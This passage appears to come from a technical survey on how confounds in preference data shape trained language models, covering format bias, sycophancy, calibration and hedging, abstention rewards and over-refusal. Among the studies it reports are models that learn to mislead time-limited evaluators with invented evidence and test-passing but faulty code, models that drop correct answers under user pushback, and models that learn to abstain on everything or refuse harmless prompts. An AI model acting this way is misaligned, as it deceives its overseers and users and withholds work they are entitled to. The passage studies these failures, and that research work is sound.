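Because the equilibrium depends only on averages, collecting more pairs from the same source makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't change the averages themselves. In the first dataset, the confound's weight has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 pairs and 0.02 with 10,000. The larger dataset makes the estimate of 0.42 more certain but doesn't move it closer to zero.

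Moya and colleagues make this precise by splitting the shortfall at deployment into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

$J_Q$ measures how well a set of weights predicts preferences at deployment. $\theta_Q^*$ is the set that predicts them best, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ is the set that unlimited training data would produce, and $\hat\theta$ is the set learned from the actual data. The estimation part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, but the shift part does not depend on that number. In a simulation where the confounds reversed at deployment, increasing the training set from 200 pairs to 50,000 raised accuracy on familiar pairs, but accuracy on reversed pairs levelled off just below chance.

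*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar plateau in robotics. Standard reward models for robot manipulation improved only slightly with more data before reaching a ceiling, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features.

How much harm the weight does depends on how the confound behaves after training. If the value's average difference stays the same, the objective changes by approximately

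$$\frac{1}{2}\, w_c\, (m_c^{\text{deployment}} - m_c^{\text{training}})$$

For the first dataset, the average margin in favour of the preferred response is 0.16, and half of it comes from the confound. If better responses have more of the confound as often at deployment as in training, the average margin stays at 0.16. If the confound is no longer correlated with better responses, the average margin falls to 0.08, and the confound adds noise to individual comparisons. If the correlation reverses, the average margin falls to zero.

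In a hypothetical example from Moya and colleagues, the safe responses in the training data are usually hedged. On data where hedging is equally common in safe and unsafe responses, the model underrates safe answers that are direct. On data where hedging is more common in unsafe responses, it may rate those responses as safe.

This analysis compares existing responses, but a language model also writes its own. For a log-linear policy, a weight of $w_c$ on the confound multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{w_c/\beta}$ for each additional unit of the confound. That factor is about 55 when $w_c = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Training usually stops well short of this equilibrium, but the calculation shows how a modest preference in the data can become a strong tendency in the model's writing.

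### Surface features in real preference data

Chosen responses in widely used datasets contain more of several surface features on average. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that, in human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred responses and 32% of the others. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, had similar differences. These counts do not show how much of the preference is deserved.

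In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs, whose two responses differ mainly in one feature, to separate that feature from the quality that often comes with it. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to contain more of it, then rewrote the result to contain less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original would also measure the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

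They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority, not a mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

The four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people did in 20.9%, so the models penalised jargon much less than people did. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was low.

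The results for agreement with the user show why both measures are useful. The reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but often on different pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since people often disagreed with each other too.

People mildly disliked the five features when little else differed (the average correlation with their choices was −0.12), while a strong reward model's choices moderately favoured them (+0.36).

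Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They suggest that training turned such imbalances into stronger preferences. This explanation fits the mean-bias route, but they did not test it by training a reward model on balanced data. In ordinary pairs, jargon may also come with expertise, which raters have good reason to reward. Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs that penalised each feature reduced the skew, so training data can change the preference, whatever first caused it.

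### A format bias from a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the causal link by adding a bias to a dataset. They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0 and removed the examples that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs of otherwise identical responses in which the formatted version was always labeled as preferred, and trained a reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often the model preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs for each format.

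| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The equilibrium helps explain why so few were enough. If a share $p$ of pairs has $\Delta v = 0$ and $\Delta c = 1$, and no other pair differs in the confound, then $m_c$ and $S_{cc}$ both equal $p$, and the weight is $2m_c/S_{cc} = 2$ for any $p$. A smaller share slows learning but doesn't lower the weight that training approaches. Under the full loss, the weight would keep growing because no pair contradicts it. The same 500 pairs would probably matter less in a dataset where formatted responses often lost.

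The researchers then used their reward models to train language models. They first had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each prompt, and ran DPO on the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models, including the one with no added bias. Removing formatted examples from that reward model's data was not enough to prevent this.

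Repeating the process made the bias stronger. In iterative DPO, the updated model writes new responses in each round and the reward model labels them. One round on 20,000 prompts, starting from a model that used less formatting, produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains on the model's latest responses, had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can earn reward more easily by changing its format than by improving its content.

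### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

The choice of training method may also affect how much a confound matters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. SFT trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses. DPO uses pairs of responses, while KTO uses individual responses labelled good or bad. For each task, either 10% or 90% of the training examples contained a misleading pattern. The table shows average accuracy at 10%, then at 90%.

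| Task and pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Mathematics: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Questions about a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Questions about a text: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
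| Questions about a text: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |

Irrelevant words and dates made little difference to accuracy under any method. The largest drop came from training on "no answer", the pattern closest to excessive refusal. Accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points with SFT and only 2.5 with DPO.

These results don't show that DPO resists confounds. SFT ran for three passes over the data and DPO for only one, and SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on the text questions was about 31% in all four datasets at the 10% level, which suggests that it may have changed the models very little. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned a surface feature, because a model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer every question correctly.

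## Training honesty and calibration when raters prefer confident, agreeable answers

A model is honest when it says what it takes to be true. It is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can have either property without the other. If it repeats a falsehood it learned from its training text, it is honest but wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is calibrated, even if its internal states could be used to tell the answers it knows from its guesses.

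Honesty and calibration are hard to teach through preference training because a rater comparing two responses often cannot tell which is more honest or better calibrated, but can tell at once which sounds more confident or agrees with the user.

### Measuring the two values

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

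$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. If the model gave 60% confidence for all ten answers, the ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which ones to trust.

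The Brier score is more informative here. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better on both measures.

| Stated confidence on ten answers, six of them correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five and 60% on five, with three correct in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
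| 100% on the six correct answers, 0% on the four wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

Measuring honesty requires an estimate of what the model believes. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new responses support each assertion. That share is the model's own confidence in the assertion, $\text{conf}_M(A)$. A second model rates how decisively the original response words it, $\text{dec}(A)$, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a response with $N$ assertions is

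$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}_M(A_n)\big|$$

If a model replies that the capital of Australia is definitely Sydney, but only 8 of the 20 new responses name Sydney, its confidence is 0.4, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.4. The reply "It might be Sydney", with a decisiveness of 0.4, would have a faithfulness of 1 even though Sydney is the wrong answer.

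Liu and colleagues tested 16 models and found that they mostly failed to express their uncertainty faithfully. Methods that match confidence to accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse, so training for calibration does not automatically produce honesty. Resampling a model's responses is only a proxy for measuring its beliefs, since a model that has learned to repeat a falsehood will repeat it in all 20 responses.

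### What a single pair leaves out

Calibration belongs to a set of answers. One correct answer given with 70% confidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

Even a rater who knows the truth can produce misleading labels. If the rater compares two versions of the same answer, one marked "95% sure" and the other "70% sure", they will sensibly pick the first when the answer is right and the second when it is wrong. Across many questions on which the model has a 70% chance of being right, the 95% version wins 70% of the comparisons. If the reward model cannot tell which answers are right, Bradley-Terry training gives the 95% version a lead of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, on every question. A policy that maximises this reward will say "95% sure" every time but be right only 70% of the time. The comparisons show whether confidence should go up or down, but not by how much.

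Whether a response is honest depends on what the model believes, which the text alone doesn't show. The two responses in a preference pair often come from other models, so the label cannot reflect what the model in training believes. If the chosen response states an obscure fact correctly, a model that knows the fact learns to say what it believes, but a model that doesn't know it learns to assert things without grounds.

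Raters still have to choose, and they can judge a response by whether it agrees with the user or sounds plausible rather than by whether it is honest.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Much of the early evidence that human feedback encourages it comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In its analysis of human comparisons, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

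The same researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored agreement, because each agreeing reply was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

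Using this preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made a model less likely to shift its answers towards the user's beliefs or repeat the user's mistakes. But reinforcement learning against the preference model made it more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case against human raters. It points out that agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. The study used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how far each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The preferred response agreed more than the other response more often than it agreed less, by 10.6 percentage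 points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' comparisons collected by Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed equally with the user.

Some of the larger gaps occurred when the user was right, such as the 14.5-point gap for valid factual claims in HH-RLHF. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups consisted of different people and received different instructions, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

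Agreement with users can cause problems in training even when the users are right. If users are usually right, agreement correlates with truth, and a model gives more weight to a confound that correlates with the intended value when it represents that value poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the similar possibility that raters may reward agreement for good reasons while a model learns the broader rule that agreement is rewarded.

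Reward models appear to have learned something like this rule. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of their five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored agreement with the user highest in 24% to 63% of cases. One model, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored agreement highest for 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones.

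### Plausible wrong answers

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on such judgments. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

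The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and 14.3 on the programs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it with the first reward model. On programs, that share rose by 18.3 points.

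The evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. The question-answering model selected favourable evidence or invented it, and made consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. The programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

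Wen and colleagues showed that training can make answers more plausible without making them more accurate. The time limits on evaluators probably made this effect larger, but the first reward model had learned from evaluators with no time limit, so careful labelling did not prevent it. The study did not measure what the models took to be true, so it did not show that the models were asserting things they represented as false.

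### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In the experiments so far, a careful reader could in principle find the problem by looking at the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where looking at the pairs does not reveal it (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions.

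In their two-turn test, the model answered a factual multiple-choice question and the user then objected, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook gives a different answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, with 11 versions of the objection, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

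Almost nothing in the DPO data resembled this situation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of those contained a sycophantic reply. A language model rated the pairs, and agreement with the user was about equally rare in chosen responses (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time, so the labels favoured correcting the user.

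Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to how the developers had made about half of the pairs. In this half, nobody judged the responses. Every chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. When the source alone decides the label, the reward that best explains the labels is

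$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write the response. Anything that the larger model tends to do more than the smaller one raises this reward. On the two-turn test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

The researchers then trained 15 new models on the same prompts, with different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. With the original sources, training on these pairs alone raised the model's sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%, while training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped lowered it from 12% to 0.6%.

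The swap is strong evidence that the contrast between the two sources caused the change, though it doesn't show that sycophancy in particular passed from one model to the other. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so a big difference in sycophancy usually came with a big difference in size and ability. The formula explains why the trained model would come to resemble Qwen3-32B on the prompts in the data, but not why the resemblance extends to arguments with users, which the data barely contain.

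Filtering the preference pairs did not help. The first method compared the model's internal activations on the test questions before and after DPO to find a direction for the change in behaviour. The researchers then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched that direction. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs left sycophancy about the same. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

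The second method, logit-linear selection, scored each pair by how much a system prompt describing sycophancy raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Under OLMo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs, and removing the highest-scoring pairs made no difference either. The method worked on another dataset whose labels did not depend on the source in this way.

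Both failures make sense if every pair contributes a little to the sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models produced as much sycophancy as training on the full dataset of 260,000, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the data at random without reducing it.

Changing how the pairs were made had more effect. In the other half of the OLMo 3 data, GPT-4.1 had judged responses from 23 models. Training only on these pairs produced less than half of the increase. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses also produced less than half, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses produced an increase at least as large as DPO's. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates. They tested only on multiple-choice questions and trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,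 so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

### The penalty for hedging

To measure the effect of a confident tone, the usual confound for calibration, Fein and colleagues put a fixed phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", in front of some answers. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for added uncertainty, they argue that a reward model that is capable on the task should rank the four versions as follows:

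$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Hedging should cost a little when the answer is right and help when it is wrong. A reward model cannot do this with a single weight for tone. Let $T = 1$ if the answer is correct and $D = 1$ if it is direct, and write the reward as

$$r = aT + bD + cTD$$

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as $a \cdot \text{correct} + b \cdot \text{confident} + c \cdot \text{correct} \cdot \text{confident}$, where each variable is 0 or 1. The ideal ranking puts confident correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and confident wrong answers. This requires $a \ge 0$, $b \le 0$ and $b + c \ge 0$. Without the interaction term, $b$ has to be zero, so hedging has no effect on the score. To reward calibration, the reward model has to combine tone with an estimate of whether the answer is right, which is harder than detecting either tone or correctness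 alone.

The five reward models departed from the ideal in the same direction. Their average loss was 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer had a hedge. The first column of figures below gives each model's loss, averaged over four datasets. The second shows how often each model still ranked the correct answer first on school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (percentage points) | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Correlation of favoured confidence with correctness |
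|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 32.0% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 0.35 |

On the mathematics problems, all five models favoured the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, but it was already close to chance on these tasks, so the small drop is not a sign of good calibration.

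The penalty often depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on a set of questions with plausible wrong options. It favoured directness in 85% of the cases it had ranked correctly and only 24% of those it had ranked wrongly, much as the ideal ranking requires.

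The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" best mainly on questions it gets right. The correlations are positive but weak for four models.

These tests used a single hedging phrase and short answers to questions with known solutions, so the penalty may be smaller for hedges that give a reason. The bias in these tests seems fairly simple, since Fein and colleagues greatly reduced it by removing one direction from the reward models' activations.

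### Stated confidence in reward models

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias with numerical confidence. They added a random confidence score, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, to responses in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was labelled chosen or rejected in RewardBench. The models ranked many more pairs wrongly when rejected responses had high scores and chosen responses had low scores.

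The researchers proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on pairs of responses that are identical except for their stated confidence scores. It is trained to reward the high-confidence version more if the response was originally chosen, and the low-confidence version more if it was rejected. This treats chosen responses as correct and rejected ones as incorrect, but people also reject correct answers, for instance because they are badly written. To reduce this problem, the researchers used only preference pairs in which the chosen response had scored much higher than the rejected one.

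The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward $\hat r$ of what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and $w = 2$. Confidence raises the reward of responses that are better than average and lowers it for the rest.

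The table shows the ECE of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had to answer without reasoning first.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| PPO | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
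| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

With ordinary PPO, calibration improved slightly on three of these four datasets, as measured by ECE. It worsened on all four when some training prompts asked the model for a confidence score and the unmodified reward model then scored the result. This second setup tests the bias more directly, because it is the only one where the model could earn reward by stating a higher number. Both corrections lowered the ECE, with little change in accuracy.

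Much of the improvement probably came from lowering confidence in general. One way to test whether a model is more confident when it is right is to calculate how often a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. Chance is 50%, and PPO-C scored between 49% and 59% on the six datasets that Leng and colleagues tested with this model, which is only a little better than giving every answer the same confidence.

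The form of the reward may help explain this. In PPO-C, the reward changes with the stated confidence $s$ at the constant rate $w(\hat r - \bar r)$, so the best confidence is always 1 for an above-average response and 0 for any other. PPO-M has the same difficulty as the pairs marked "95% sure" and "70% sure". Neither method makes 70% the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

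### Rewarding calibration directly

When a program can check the answer, developers can do without raters and reward calibration itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

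If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the stated confidence is 70%, and 0.40 if it is 100%. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A reward of this kind, called a proper scoring rule, encourages both honesty and calibration, since the model earns the most by reporting its actual estimate.

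Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the correctness part alone, the model is not penalized for guessing with full confidence. With the confidence part alone, the expected reward of a calibrated answer is $-p(1-p)$, or −0.21 for $p = 0.7$, and the model could score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Even with both parts, if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared error, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

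Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
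| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting helped less than the reward did, since asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

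An ECE of 0.21 on questions unlike those in training is still high. On such questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The method also needs an answer key, which does not exist for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tried to get models to do this through prompting. They told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 times as many points as a correct one would gain, and that "I don't know" would score zero. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question, compared with zero for one that never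 answers.

Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, builds the penalty into training. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 83% for $\lambda = 5$, 91% for $\lambda = 10$ and 95% for $\lambda = 20$.

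Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. A model that had learned only to say "I don't know" more often would have abstained equally on both.

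On harder mathematics problems, a larger model's rate of wrong answers fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 6.25% with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, while it still answered 87.6% of the problems correctly. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and answered only about 63% correctly. When a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty.

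A large penalty can cause the opposite failure, in which abstaining becomes the learned surface feature. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with $\lambda = 20$ ended up abstaining on everything. The model trained with $\lambda = 10$ abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300.

The $\lambda = 20$ model probably stopped answering because abstaining scored better early in training. With that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time and cannot yet tell which answers are right averages −7.4 per answer, so it gains by abstaining everywhere. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. Once every response is "I don't know", none scores above average, so training no longer pushes the model to answer. The $\lambda = 10$ model probably recovered because it never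 stopped answering completely.

Preference pairs can produce blanket hedging too. To correct overconfidence, a developer might add pairs in which the hedged version of an answer always wins. In the formula with $T$ and $D$, this makes $b$ negative but leaves $c$ at zero, so the reward model penalises directness even when the answer is correct. The pairs teach calibration only if hedged versions win for wrong answers and direct versions win for right ones, and only if the model can tell the two kinds of answer apart. Hedging everything is also unfaithful by Liu and colleagues' measure. A model that gives the same answer in all 20 samples but words it with a decisiveness of 0.5 has a faithfulness of only 0.5.

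## Training refusal when alarming words predict harm

To refuse appropriately, a model must tell harmful requests apart from harmless ones that look similar. It should answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program, but not "How do I kill a person?" A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Researchers call the second failure over-refusal.

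Alarming words in the prompt, such as "kill" or "bomb", are the main confound because they are more common in harmful requests. The responses contain confounds too. Refusals in training data are often short and apologetic, and many open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model can learn this style without learning when to refuse.

### Why an alarming word cancels within a pair

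Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so any points that a reward model adds just because the prompt contains "kill" cancel when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, as the partition function $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The word can affect training only if it changes the two scores by different amounts, for example by raising the score only for refusals.

Let $H = 1$ if the request is harmful and $W = 1$ if it contains an alarming word. The score for refusing minus the score for answering is then

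$$d = b_0 + b_H H + b_W W$$

Here $b_0$ is a general preference for refusing, $b_H$ is the weight on the value, and $b_W$ is the weight on the confound. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so no feature of the prompt can raise them all. A developer who looks only for surface differences between chosen and rejected responses will therefore miss this confound.

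The table shows $d$ for four prompts under three sets of weights. A positive number favours refusing.

| Prompt | Right response | Harm rule ($b_H = 4$, $b_W = 0$) | Word rule ($b_H = 0$, $b_W = 4$) | Mixture ($b_H = 0.4$, $b_W = 3.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | Refuse | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| How do I open a bank account in my neighbour's name? | Refuse | +2 | −2 | −1.6 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Answer | −2 | +2 | +1.6 |
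| How do I bake bread? | Answer | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In all three cases $b_0 = -2$. All three sets of weights fit a dataset with only the first and last kinds of prompt equally well, so the result of training depends on which feature is easier to use. If the word feature is three times as large as the harm feature inside the model, its contribution grows nine times as fast, which gives the mixture in the last column. That model refuses the Python question with probability 83% and the bank question with probability only 17%.

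Adding the Python question, with the answer marked as chosen, rules out the word rule. If the effects of harm and the word add up, three kinds of prompt are enough to determine all three weights. But the two may interact, so a dataset needs all four kinds. Without prompts like the bank question, a model can learn to refuse only requests that are both harmful and alarming. It can also learn to over-refuse, by refusing any request that is harmful or alarming, if the dataset has no prompts like the Python question. If every prompt is harmful, the data cannot separate $b_H$ from $b_0$, and the model may learn to refuse everything.

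*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested 120 prompts of each kind and estimated $b_H$ at 5.12 and $b_W$ at 2.20, so harm mattered more than alarming words, but the words still mattered.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

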